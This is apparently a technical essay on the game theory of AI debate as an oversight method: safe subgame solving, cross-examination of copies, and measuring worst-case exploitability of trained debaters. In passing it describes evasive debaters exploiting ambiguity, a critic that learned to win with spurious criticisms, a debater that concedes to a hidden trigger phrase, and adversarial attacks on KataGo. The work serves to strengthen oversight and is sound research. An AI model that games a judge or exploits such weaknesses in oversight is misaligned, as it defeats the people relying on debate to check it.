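The argument fails if the notes contain something that matters to the outcome. If the proposer ran a test while reasoning and didn't disclose the result, the proposer has evidence that the challenger lacks. A penalty for long reasoning would have a similar effect, because two debates with the same transcript could then end in different payoffs.

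### Rules that create hidden states

Simultaneous statements hide information only briefly. Irving and colleagues suggest them in case speaking first turns out to be an advantage or a disadvantage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes them in its formal definition. Both messages in a round depend only on earlier rounds, and debaters who take turns send empty messages in between. Each debater's information set contains every message the other might be writing until both messages appear and everything is public again.

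A search can therefore start between rounds from a single position, without a gadget. It has to solve the round as a whole, and the solution is often a mixed strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. A debater that instead predicts its opponent's message and prepares the best reply is doing unsafe solving.

If only one debater has a piece of evidence, it stays hidden until someone reveals it. Irving and colleagues discuss questions too large for the judge to read, such as one about a ten-gigapixel image. The debaters reveal small regions of the image as they argue. If both debaters can see the whole image, neither has an informational advantage. If only one can, a complete subgame must include every image that fits the regions revealed so far. The rules must also prevent a debater from faking a region, since debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

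Cross-examination hides parts of the debate from a copy of one of the debaters. Barnes and Christiano describe it in *Debate update* as a remedy for ambiguity. In their experiments with human debaters, the dishonest side could make a vague claim and later choose whichever meaning suited it. Their protocol therefore saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. The debater must either commit to one meaning from the start or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

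This is easy to arrange with a language model by deleting the relevant messages from its context. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also uses copies to toss coins. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the next step of a computation. The copies cannot communicate, so their numbers are in effect simultaneous moves, and the result is fair if at least one number is truly random.

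### Copies and imperfect recall

A debater and its copy share the same payoff, so it is natural to model them as one player. But this player lacks the perfect recall that the guarantee requires, because the copy doesn't know what the original has written since the two separated. A small invented example shows the problem.

A proposer has used a term with two readings. It must now defend one of them, while the challenger asks a saved copy of the proposer which reading it meant. The challenger must prepare an attack on one reading before it hears either answer. The proposer receives +1 if the two answers agree and the attack targets the other reading, and −1 otherwise.

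Suppose the original chooses reading 1 with probability *p* and the copy independently chooses it with probability *q*. The proposer wins with probability *pq* if the challenger attacks reading 2, and with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if it attacks reading 1. The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/4, so the proposer cannot guarantee itself an expected payoff above −1/2. However, the challenger cannot hold the proposer's expected payoff below 0, because the original and the copy could both choose whichever reading the challenger attacks less often. In an equilibrium, the highest payoff the proposer can guarantee would have to equal the lowest payoff the challenger can hold it to, so this game has no equilibrium.

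The safety proof also fails. Suppose the challenger attacks each reading half the time. If the copy answers "reading 1", its expected payoff is −(1 − *p*), which is 0 if the original always chooses reading 1 and −1 if it never does. The copy's information set therefore has no CBV until we specify the original's strategy, so the proof cannot work backwards through that set.

A search can also directly lower the proposer's worst case. If the original and the copy follow the same hidden coin toss, they always agree, the attack fails half the time, and the proposer's worst case is 0. Now suppose the original searches in the middle of the debate, finds both readings equally good, and tosses a new coin, while the copy still follows the old toss. They then agree only half the time, and the worst case drops to −1/2.

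### What subgame solving for teams offers

Zhang, Carminati and colleagues (2022), in *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games*, study teams whose members can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during play. They point out that their whole analysis applies equally to two-player games with imperfect recall. A debater and its saved copies fit this description.

Their method differs from ordinary subgame solving in two ways. First, the team may use shared randomness that its opponents cannot see, like the hidden coin in the example, which ensures that an equilibrium exists. For a language model, this would mean saving the same random seed with every copy. Second, the method plans for the team as a whole. It tracks which positions are possible given the team's plan and what all its members know, and at each step it gives every member an instruction for each private observation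 that member might have made. "Both choose reading 1" is then a single move, which avoids the problem of one member forgetting what another did.

With these changes, Zhang and colleagues define a team version of maxmargin and prove that using it in every subgame reached produces a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint. A safety guarantee with cross-examination is therefore possible in principle.

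However, the algorithm takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets to track can grow exponentially with the size of the game, and finding a team's best response, which it does repeatedly, is NP-hard in general. Zhang and colleagues keep the problem manageable by starting from a blueprint that mixes only a few plans and adding one best response at a time. They tested this on 16 small card and dice games in which a team played against a single opponent. When the search had about as much time per move as five iterations on the full game, it closed 65% of the gap between blueprint and equilibrium on average, ranging from 8.5% to 95.2%.

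When both sides of a debate face cross-examination, each side is a team. The theorem covers this case, but the efficient algorithm needs one side to be a single player or a team with few sets to track. The method also assumes a clock that everyone can follow. If a challenger may question two copies in either order, and neither copy can tell whether it came first, no consistent clock exists, so the rules would have to fix the order of questioning.

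Protocol designers may also be reluctant to allow a shared seed. Cross-examination is meant to make evasion difficult, but the shared coin in the example raises the evasive proposer's guaranteed payoff from −1/2 to 0. The definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also calls for independent copies.

### Flaws that are too costly to find

Irving and colleagues remark in a footnote, but do not develop the idea, that limited model capacity can make a perfect-information game act like one with imperfect information. This suggests an interpretation, not an established result, in which a challenger that cannot find a flaw in the time available is in the same position as if the rules hid the flaw, even though the question and the argument determine where it is. The challenger could then build a gadget game with one entrance for each possible location.

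Whether the rest of a transcript is a proper subgame depends first on what the proposer knows. Suppose a proposer multiplies two large primes and claims that the product is prime. The proposer knows the factors because it chose them, but the challenger sees only the product and cannot factor it, so the factors are much like private evidence.

Barnes and Christiano give a different example using RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor in practice. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore has no prime factors. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims must be false, but neither knows which, so neither has an informational advantage. Both can therefore average over the possibilities, as they do over the judge's votes. The subgame then has one entrance and needs no gadget, but searching it gains little, because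 if an argument has one flaw in *n* steps and the judge can check only one step, the challenger wins with probability 1/*n*, however well it plays. Arguments like this are a problem for debate itself, as a later section discusses.

The case where the proposer knows the factors is more promising, but it is hard to say what the challenger's information set would contain. The challenger has seen the number, and only one pair of primes multiplies to it, so any position in the set with different factors would be mathematically impossible.

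One could replace these impossible positions with other questions that look alike to the challenger but have their flaws in different places. This fits the formal version of debate, which averages over a distribution of questions. But the challenger can easily tell two large numbers apart and may even respond to them differently, though it cannot use the difference to find their factors. Which questions belong in the same information set therefore depends on how much the challenger can compute. Searching adds computation, so the information set could shrink during the search that relies on it.

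Listing the entrances is easy if the argument has numbered steps, but the gadget also requires a probability and an opt-out payoff for each one. To calculate these, the challenger would have to know, for example, how the proposer would fare if the flaw were in step 7, even though no version of this argument has a flaw there. A developer could plant flaws in similar arguments and measure the results, but this would only give estimates of the payoffs, and the guarantee requires exact values.

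The theorem itself also handles computational limits badly. Giving the challenger more computation is harmless, because the challenger can always ignore what it has learned and play the blueprint. But exploitability is a worst case over all possible proposers, including those that no computer could run. Suppose the blueprint loses 0.5 to a proposer that can factor huge numbers and nothing to any other. Suppose also that the search returns a strategy that loses at most 0.4, but loses that much to a simple trick. Exploitability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, as the theorem guarantees, but the worst case against proposers that could exist rises from 0 to 0.4.

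Restricting the game to feasible proposers doesn't solve this, because the proof assumes that a proposer can combine its best replies at all entrances, which a model of limited size may not be able to do. For example, a game might have two equally likely entrances. Against the blueprint, a feasible proposer can earn 1 at whichever entrance it chooses, but then earns 0 at the other, so it averages 0.5. Against the new strategy, it can earn 0.9 at both with a single trick. The challenger's worst-case loss therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the proposer's best value at each entrance falls from 1 to 0.9.

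Treating an unfound flaw as hidden may still help a challenger choose a cautious strategy. But the safety proof does not apply without a fixed set of positions and a proposer that can combine its best replies.

### The size of a complete subgame

When the rules do hide something, a complete subgame can include many more possibilities than either player thinks could be true. Suppose a document contains between 1 and *N* errors, and the true number is 4. The challenger knows that it is 4 or 5, and the proposer knows that it is 3 or 4. The challenger must allow for 5 errors, in which case the proposer would think there are 5 or 6. That proposer would have to allow for a challenger who thinks there are 6 or 7, and so on up to *N*. The same reasoning from the proposer's side extends down to 1, so a complete subgame has to include all *N* numbers even though each debater is unsure between only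 two. This example adapts one by Zhang and Sandholm to debate.

They define this formally with a network of positions, in which two positions are linked if some player cannot tell them apart. The order-1 set is the player's own information set *I*. The order-2 set adds every position linked to one in *I*, which covers what the opponent might consider possible. The order-3 set adds every position linked to those, and so on. The common-knowledge closure contains every position reachable from *I* through these links. All the gadget methods described so far require this closure.

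In two-player Texas hold'em, the closure has at most about 1.6 million positions, and special techniques let solvers treat it as if it had about a thousand. In dark chess, a single information set can contain 10⁷ positions, and the order-2 set can contain 10¹⁴ or more. The following table applies the same idea to debate.

| Rules of the debate | What is hidden | Starting positions of a complete subgame | Gadget needed? |
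|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking, everything public | Nothing | One | No |
| Turn-taking with private reasoning | The opponent's notes | One, after merging equivalent positions | No |
| Simultaneous statements | The opponent's current message | One, if the search starts between rounds | No |
| Private evidence | What the opponent holds | Up to one for each combination of evidence | Yes |
| Cross-examined copies | Later messages, from the copy | Sets of positions for the whole team | Yes, in the team version |

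Private evidence may be manageable if it consists of a few pass/fail test results. But a private free-text note of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Most would be gibberish, but no program could list even the plausible ones, and a learned model could at best sample from them.

### Solving only part of the subgame

Zhang and Sandholm propose searching without the full closure. In the simplest form of their method, order-1 knowledge-limited subgame solving, the player reconsiders its strategy only for positions in its own information set. It assumes it would follow the blueprint everywhere else, so it can calculate the opponent's payoffs there in advance and discard those positions. In the example of the document with errors, this leaves two positions instead of *N*.

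They prove that this form of the method is not safe, using a game that again has a simple debate version. In that version, the challenger receives one of 100 private notes, none of which affects the outcome, and then attacks one of two claims. The proposer, who has not seen the note, secretly chooses one claim to back with its only strong source. The proposer wins a point if the challenger attacks the backed claim and loses a point otherwise.

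The best strategy is to attack each claim half the time. The blueprint attacks claim 1 with probability 0.52 whatever the note, so its exploitability is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. If the challenger receives note 37 and searches, it assumes that it would attack claim 1 with probability 0.52 after any other note. Its best choice is then to attack claim 2 every time it receives note 37, which lowers the average probability of attacking claim 1 to 0.5148 and exploitability to about 0.03. But the same calculation applies to every note, so a challenger that searches in every debate always attacks claim 2. A proposer that always backs claim 2 then wins every time, and exploitability rises from 0.04 to 1.

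The notes are as irrelevant as the private reasoning discussed earlier, and a search that merged the notes would find the right mixture. The mistake is correcting the same overall error separately for each note.

Zhang and Sandholm offer three ways to restore some form of safety. The first is to write each solution permanently into the blueprint. The player uses the updated blueprint in later games but does not play the new solution in the current one. In the example, the first three notes to come up switch to claim 2. The average is then down to 0.5044, so a search on a fourth note makes only the small correction still needed to reach 0.5. Exploitability never rises during these updates.

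This works if the same situations keep coming up, but a debater rarely sees the same transcript twice. Training the model on its search results might help it generalise, but it would also change the model's replies elsewhere, and the theorem does not cover those changes.

The second way is to ration the search. Two of the challenger's information sets conflict if the proposer cannot tell some position in one from some position in the other. The challenger may search in any collection of sets that do not conflict, provided the collection also includes every earlier set that leads to them. A player can also choose such a collection at random before play. In the example, all 100 notes conflict with one another, so the challenger may search in only one debate in 100. With perfect information, no sets conflict, so the challenger may always search, in line with the earlier proof. Rationing gives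 a full guarantee, but a debater may search less often when the rules hide more information.

The third way accepts a weaker guarantee. If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, searching everywhere produces what Zhang and Sandholm call an affine equilibrium, a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For example, if attacking a claim with probability 0.4 and attacking it with probability 0.5 were both equilibrium strategies, attacking it with probability 0.7 would qualify, since −2 · 0.4 + 3 · 0.5 = 0.7. No opponent can exploit such a strategy without leaving equilibrium play and risking being exploited in return.

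This is of little use to a trained debater, which is very unlikely to be in exact equilibrium. The blueprint in the example was only 0.04 away from equilibrium, and the search still turned it into a strategy that loses every time. Including a few more positions doesn't clearly help either. The proofs for rationing and for affine equilibria work for the order-1 set and for the full closure, but not for the sets in between.

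In practice, the simplest form did much better than the worst case suggests. Zhang and Sandholm weakened blueprints for nine small games by forcing them to play partly at random, then searched at every information set without any of the three safeguards. Exploitability fell in all nine, for example from 0.181 to 0.125 in a version of Liar's dice. It rose only in another game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. This was a variant of matching pennies with 100 hidden numbers, which they had designed as an illustration. Their dark chess program lost 9–1 to the top-rated human player, but Kubíček and colleagues report that subgame solving has since led to superhuman play in that game as well.

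The theory suggests that the method is most dangerous when a blueprint makes the same mistake everywhere, as the challenger with the notes does. The forced randomness was such a mistake, but it caused no harm in the nine ordinary games. A language model may well make similar mistakes, such as attacking the first claim too often whatever evidence it holds, but nobody appears to have tested knowledge-limited search on debaters.

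## How exploitable a neural debater is, and what can be measured

The safety theorem applies to any blueprint, whether a trained debater or a program that answers every message with random words, because it only compares what the opponent can earn before and after the search. In either case, it guarantees only that the search will not make the worst case worse.

### A floor at the blueprint's own worst case

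Suppose an honest debater wins 90% of its debates against the opponents it met in training and 40% against a best response. Safe search then guarantees it a win rate of at least 40% against any opponent, but does not guarantee 90% even against the training opponents.

A small invented game shows how the 90% can disappear. In the last round, both debaters write at the same time. The opponent raises either its usual objection or a rare one, and the honest debater has room to prepare for only one. The honest debater's chances of winning are as follows.

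| Honest debater prepares for | Opponent raises the usual objection | Opponent raises the rare objection |
|---|---|---|
| The usual objection | 90% | 40% |
| The rare objection | 40% | 60% |

The blueprint always prepares for the usual objection, so its worst-case win rate is 40%. An exact search prepares for the usual objection with probability 2/7, which gives the honest debater a 54.3% chance of winning whichever objection comes. This raises the worst case by 14.3 points but lowers the win rate against the familiar opponents from 90% to 54.3%. A developer who looked only at matches against those opponents would conclude the search was broken.

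The blueprint's exploitability in this game is 14.3 points, the difference between the 54.3% that equilibrium play wins and the blueprint's 40%. The 50-point gap between 90% and 40% is mostly due to how weak the training opponents were.

In practice, a developer knows a figure like the 90% but not one like the 40%. The guarantee still holds, but nobody can say what level of performance it protects.

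How much a search is likely to help also depends on how exploitable the debater already is. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, tested search in three small games, using three neural network blueprints from different stages of training in each. When the blueprint was highly exploitable, every search method they tried improved it. With the strongest blueprints for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, resolving seemed to increase exploitability slightly. They suspect that the solver had too little time to converge and that its estimates were noisy. A developer who does not know a debater's exploitability cannot tell which of these results to expect.

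### How developers train and score debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The training data came from self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself. This training made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to show. They measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training.

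Kenton and colleagues also used self-play. They trained the model to propose solutions on about half of each batch and to criticise them on the other half. They compared four debate runs, which differed in word limit or prompt, with three runs that had no challenger. As an approximate ceiling, they also trained a model directly on the correct answers, and it reached 77.3% accuracy. Debate training closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the runs without a challenger and this ceiling. As training continued, accuracy declined in the runs without a challenger but not in the debate runs.

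A steady win rate in self-play is weak evidence that the debaters have stopped improving, because both roles may be improving together. Kenton and colleagues therefore played each checkpoint against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. The proposer kept improving against a fixed challenger for about the first 40% of training, and the challenger against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that they saw no consistent progress and no clear cycling. This is useful evidence that training had settled, but all the opponents came from the same run and had learned similar habits, so the test would miss any weakness that none of them had discovered.

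They also started training under more hostile conditions, prompting the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs, the challenger to mislead the judge. Training overrode the proposer's prompt, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. They call this a relatively mild stress test. Neither player was trained to find weaknesses in a finished debater.

Other training experiments in 2026 had less encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in the protocol where one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still found misaligned incentives.

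Many debate experiments score the judge without training the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. When one model plays both debaters, a trick it doesn't know cannot affect the result, however well the trick would work for someone who knew it.

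None of these experiments appears to estimate a trained debater's worst-case loss, which would require freezing the finished debater and training a new opponent solely to beat it. Kenton and colleagues came close twice. In preliminary runs, they trained a proposer against a frozen challenger, but the challenger was an off-the-shelf model, and they report only that the runs did no better than training without one. In another experiment, they froze the proposer and trained a challenger, but they rewarded the challenger for leading the judge to the correct verdict rather than for winning.

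### Three ways to look for the worst case

Finding the best response to a frozen debater is a one-player problem, because the debater's replies can be treated as chance events.

In a small game, a program can solve this problem exactly by working backwards from the final positions, much as in the safety proof, and keeping the opponent's best move at each information set. The value at the start is the most any opponent can get. Brown and Sandholm did this for their simplified poker games, and Kubicek and colleagues did it for games as small as Battleship on a two-by-two board.

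In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues had to use matches instead of measuring exploitability. Their searching player won over 80% of its Battleship games against one that did not search. The theoretically unsafe method often did better than resolving in the matches, whereas resolving had reduced the exploitability of weak blueprints the most in the small games. The games differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it fits their warning that matches are an imperfect substitute for exploitability.

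A second method, local best response, looks one action ahead to choose its attack. Lisý and Bowling used it on poker programs. A version for debate could write a few dozen attacks, sample the frozen debater's replies to each, and send the attack that leaves the judge least convinced. It would need no training, but it would probably miss traps that take several messages to set up, since it looks only one exchange ahead.

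The third method is to train an adversary by reinforcement learning, with the frozen debater as its only opponent. This method can find long traps and works in games far too large to enumerate. Researchers call the result approximate exploitability because the adversary is an approximate best response.

### Why a failed attack certifies nothing

The worst case is the maximum of the opponent's payoff over every possible opponent. Any particular adversary τ′ is only one of them, so for a debater σ

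exp(σ) = max_τ *u*(σ, τ) − *v* ≥ *u*(σ, τ′) − *v*,

where *u* is the opponent's payoff and *v* is what the opponent would get in equilibrium. A trained adversary therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins 600 of 1,000 debates on fresh questions, the debater's worst-case win rate is very probably below 43%. If it wins only 50 of them, the worst case could still be anything from about 5% less than perfect down to zero.

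As an extreme example, suppose a debater argues flawlessly but concedes whenever its opponent uses a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ such phrases. An adversary could train for a billion debates without finding the right one, since it would get no reward for coming close. The debater would look excellent on every measurement, although anyone who knew the phrase could beat it every time.

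Ordinary training failures have the same effect. The adversary may be too small, or its training may stop too early or settle on a mediocre attack. If several adversaries with different starting points and budgets all fail to win, that is stronger evidence that the debater is hard to exploit, but it still doesn't give an upper bound on exploitability.

This also makes it hard to check by experiment whether a search was safe. Suppose one adversary holds the blueprint to a 45% win rate, and another holds the searching debater to 50%. The true worst-case win rates could be 40% and 10%. An adversary trained against the blueprint can't be reused for the second measurement, because the search may have created weaknesses that the blueprint did not have. The second adversary has to train against the searching debater, which requires running a search in every training debate.

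The formula also contains *v*, which nobody knows for realistic debates. But comparing a debater before and after a search does not require knowing *v*, because it is the same in both cases and cancels out.

### The Go programs

The best-known example of a strong player with a terrible worst case comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with tree search. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays at a superhuman level. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

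If each side plays each colour equally often, equilibrium play wins half the games. A loss rate of 97% therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Its results against human players and other programs gave no indication of such a high figure.

KataGo was exploitable despite using search. An exact search would be unexploitable in Go, because the game has no hidden information. But KataGo has to stop its search early and rely on a neural network's estimates, and an adversary can steer the game towards positions where those estimates are badly wrong. A debater that searches with a critic has the same weakness.

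Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training the program on hand-constructed positions containing the known attack, alternating repeatedly between training attackers and training defenders, and replacing the network with one of a different architecture. Some of these defences worked against already known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old "cyclic" attack, named after the ring-shaped groups of stones it involves. A developer who had tested the defended programs only against the earlier adversaries would have thought the problem was solved.

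The gap between typical and worst-case play is likely to carry over to debate. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be a favourable case, as a narrow, adversarial game that programs already play far better than people. Debate is much broader. Self-play did not protect KataGo from attacks its own copies never tried, and there is no obvious reason it would protect a debater. Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked on other Go programs without further training, so developers should probably not assume two debaters trained in similar ways have different weaknesses.

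The size of the effect may differ between Go and debate. A game of Go lasts for hundreds of moves, which gives an adversary time to build a trap, while many debates consist of two or three messages. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, an honest debater also has an advantage that Go players lack. But an adversary in a debate can also win by fooling the judge, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner. Debates also cost much more to run than games of Go, so adversaries will get less practice, and a failure to find an attack will be weaker evidence that none exists.

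### Where an upper bound could come from

An upper bound on exploitability has to cover opponents that nobody has trained or thought of. One way to get one is to make the debate small enough to enumerate. If the debaters take four turns in total and choose each message from a list of 20 prepared statements, there are 160,000 possible transcripts. With eight votes on each, the judge would need to give 1.28 million verdicts, which is a lot but feasible. A program could then calculate the equilibrium and the best response to any debater.

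The figure would apply only to the toy debate, because a real opponent can write something not on the list. But researchers could also train adversaries in the toy debate and measure how far they fall short of the true best response. If trained adversaries typically found only half of a debater's exploitability there, we shouldn't expect them to find all of it in free text. No one seems to have published this comparison for debate.

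Another option is to limit the opponents that the bound covers. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. The scores identify the most damaging sampled critique of each solution, but a critique outside the sample could do better. If none of the 50 critiques defeats a solution, the chance that another critique from the same model would defeat it could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). A critic that drew ten more critiques and submitted the best one could then win up to 45% of the time, and one that drew 50 more could win up to 95%. Larger samples are expensive. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, Arcadia needed about 52,500 model calls per problem, which cost around $500.

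There is also a more general bound, though nobody appears to have applied it to debate. Suppose an opponent produces each sequence of messages at most *C* times as often as the training opponents would in the same situation. Each debate that it wins is then at most *C* times as likely to occur as it would be with the training opponents, so it wins at most *C* times as often as they do. In the 90/40 example, the training opponents win 10% of debates, so an opponent with *C* = 4 wins at most 40%. The best response wins 60%, so it must produce some sequences of messages at least six times as often as the training opponents do.

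For a critic that draws *n* messages from a training opponent and sends the strongest, *C* is at most *n*, so the bound is useful as long as *n* is small. It is uninformative for an opponent trained much longer. Reinforcement learning can turn a phrase that a model would have written once in a billion debates into its standard opening, which pushes *C* far above 10, the value at which the bound in this example already reaches 100%.

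The most practical upper bounds probably come from changing the rules to limit the challenger's moves. Suppose a proposer writes an argument in 40 numbered steps, and the challenger may only name one step for the judge to check. A developer can try all 40 challenges and record the proposer's lowest payoff. Doing this for 1,000 questions takes 40,000 checks, or more if the judge's verdicts vary and checks need repeating. The average of the recorded payoffs is the proposer's worst-case payoff, apart from sampling error. No challenger can do better, however much computation it has, because the developer has already tried every move the rules allow.

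These rules help much less with the challenger, because its worst case depends on every argument a proposer might write, and the proposer still writes freely. Limiting the proposer to a fixed menu of arguments would solve this problem but would also make most real questions impossible to debate. Restricting the challenger also makes errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues note that even their limits of up to 150 words can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A challenger that can only give a step number cannot explain anything, so the judge has to find the error in that step without help.

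## Estimating the opponent's values at the point of search

A gadget game uses the opponent's counterfactual best-response value (CBV) at each entrance to the subgame as the opt-out payoff, not a debater's exploitability over whole debates. A program can calculate these values exactly in small poker games, but a developer would have to estimate them in a debate, and a wrong estimate can make a dangerous strategy look safe.

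### What an opt-out payoff is in a debate

Suppose a proposer has privately tested a program and claims that it works. The challenger doesn't know whether the program passed, and it stops to search after the proposer's second message. Its gadget has two entrances, "passed" and "failed". The opt-out payoff for "failed" is the average score that a proposer who knew of the failure would get from this point on by arguing as well as possible against the challenger as trained. If the challenger also has private evidence, the average also covers what that evidence might be, weighted by probabilities that come from chance and the challenger's own play.

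The hard part is measuring what a proposer would earn by arguing "as well as possible." Suppose a proposer with a failed test has three options. Against this challenger, changing the subject would earn it −0.2, admitting the failure and calling it minor would earn 0.1, and inventing a detailed account of a pass would earn 0.4. The CBV is the highest of these, 0.4. A developer who doesn't know these figures could estimate the CBV in three ways.

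- **Rollouts.** The developer gives the proposer model the failed result, lets both models finish the debate many times as they normally would, and averages the scores. If the proposer model picks the three continuations 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the average is 0.01.
- **A critic.** A network learns to predict such averages without playing out the debate. If it learned from ordinary self-play, its target is also 0.01, and it adds its own prediction error.
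- **A trained adversary.** The developer trains a new proposer against the frozen challenger, starting from this position. An adversary that invents a pass 80% of the time and otherwise admits the failure scores 0.34.

All three figures are too low because each method scores one particular opponent. Without noise, that score is only a lower bound on the CBV, just as a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The estimate is exact only if the opponent plays a best response.

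Noise can push a single estimate in either direction, but the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If a developer tests 20 equally good tactics with a standard error of 0.1 each, the top-scoring one will on average look about 0.19 better than it is. Scoring that tactic again on fresh debates removes this bias.

An opponent may also have just written a message unlike anything in the critic's training data. Moravčík and colleagues prove for poker that the opt-out payoff can be the opponent's value just before its latest move, when it could still choose any move, instead of its value after that move. In debate, this would let a debater evaluate the more familiar transcript that came before the strange message. The substitution is safe because no message can be worth more to the opponent than its best one.

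### How much an error can cost

The following bound is derived here, but its main steps come from the proof by Moravčík and colleagues. At each entrance *I*, let *V*(*I*) be the proposer's CBV against the blueprint, *V*′(*I*) its CBV against the new strategy, and *v̂*(*I*) the estimate that the gadget uses. Let *w*(*I*) be the probability that the debate reaches *I* if the proposer does all it can to get there. The notation [*x*]⁺ means *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise.

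1. The challenger has changed nothing outside the subgame, and the proposer reaches each entrance with probability at most *w*(*I*). A best-responding proposer therefore gains at most Σ *w*(*I*) · [*V*′(*I*) − *V*(*I*)]⁺ from the change.

2. Any rise from *V* to *V*′ has to cover the distance from *V* to *v̂* and from *v̂* to *V*′, so [*V*′ − *V*]⁺ ≤ [*V*′ − *v̂*]⁺ + [*v̂* − *V*]⁺.

3. The term [*V*′ − *v̂*]⁺ is what the proposer gains in the gadget by entering instead of opting out. The challenger could have played its blueprint, which would have let the proposer gain Σ *w*(*I*) · [*V*(*I*) − *v̂*(*I*)]⁺ in total. A solution within ε of the optimum gives away at most ε more than that.

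Adding these together gives

rise in exploitability ≤ Σ *w*(*I*) · |*v̂*(*I*) − *V*(*I*)| + ε.

Moravčík and colleagues give the same formula without the weights. No weight exceeds 1, so keeping them can only tighten the bound. The earlier bound by Burch and colleagues, (*n* − 1)ε_S + ε_R, covers the case of rollouts, because their stored values come from both sides' existing strategies. It counts the largest weighted shortfall at all but one of the *n* entrances. It is tighter when the errors are equal shortfalls, but it doesn't cover estimates that are too high.

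If the challenger searches in every debate, the bounds for all the subgames it might reach add up. Searching several times within one debate adds further terms. For DeepStack's method, Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound of (*d* + 1)*k*/√*T* + (2*d* + 1)*j*ε_E after *d* searches, where *T* is the number of solver iterations per search, ε_E is the error of the value estimates, and *k* and *j* are constants that depend on the game. Both kinds of error can therefore grow linearly with the number of searches.

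### Testing the bound on the flaw debate

In the flaw debate, the correct opt-out payoffs were 0 for a flaw in step 1 and 1/2 for a flaw in step 2. Both entrances had weight 1/2, and the blueprint's exploitability was 0.5. The following table shows what happens with other payoffs if the solver itself makes no errors. As before, *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the challenger names step 1 and step 2.

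| Opt-out payoffs for steps 1 and 2 | Strategies the gadget accepts | Their exploitability | Upper bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/2 (correct) | *a* ≥ 1/2, *b* ≥ 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | *a* ≥ 1/2, any *b* | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1 and −1 | All that never concede | 0 to 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 and 0 | *a* = *b* = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 and −1/2 | *a* = 1/4, *b* = 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 |

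In the second row, the estimate for step 2 is too high by 1/2. The opt-out payoff of 1 is the most a proposer can earn by entering, so the challenger no longer has to guard against a flaw in step 2. It may name step 1 every time, which raises exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75. The weighted error is 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25, which equals this rise, so no smaller bound of this form holds in general.

Payoffs of −1 for both steps are far too low. Opting out is never better than entering, so the proposer always enters and the gadget becomes a search with a fixed 50:50 belief about the flaw. Naming either step is equally good under that belief, so every strategy that never concedes is optimal, including the true equilibrium and naming step 1 every time. The formula's upper bound of 1.75 is uninformative here because exploitability in this game cannot exceed 1.

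The estimate in the fourth row is also too low, but here it helps. The challenger can hold the proposer to 0 at both entrances, and the gadget forces the challenger to do so, which reduces exploitability to 0.25. Low estimates are harmless as long as some strategy can meet them, because that strategy also keeps the proposer from getting more than its CBV.

Estimates that are too high give no such protection and are harder to notice. An exact solution of the gadget exposes estimates that are too low to meet, because the proposer gains by entering. When the estimates are too high, the proposer opts out everywhere, so the solution looks safe.

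### Private choices multiply the errors

In the flaw debate, chance places the flaw, so the two weights add up to 1. When the opponent makes a private choice, the weights can add up to more than 1, because the opponent can reach any entrance with certainty by choosing it. In rock-paper-scissors with a hidden first move, each of the three entrances has weight 1.

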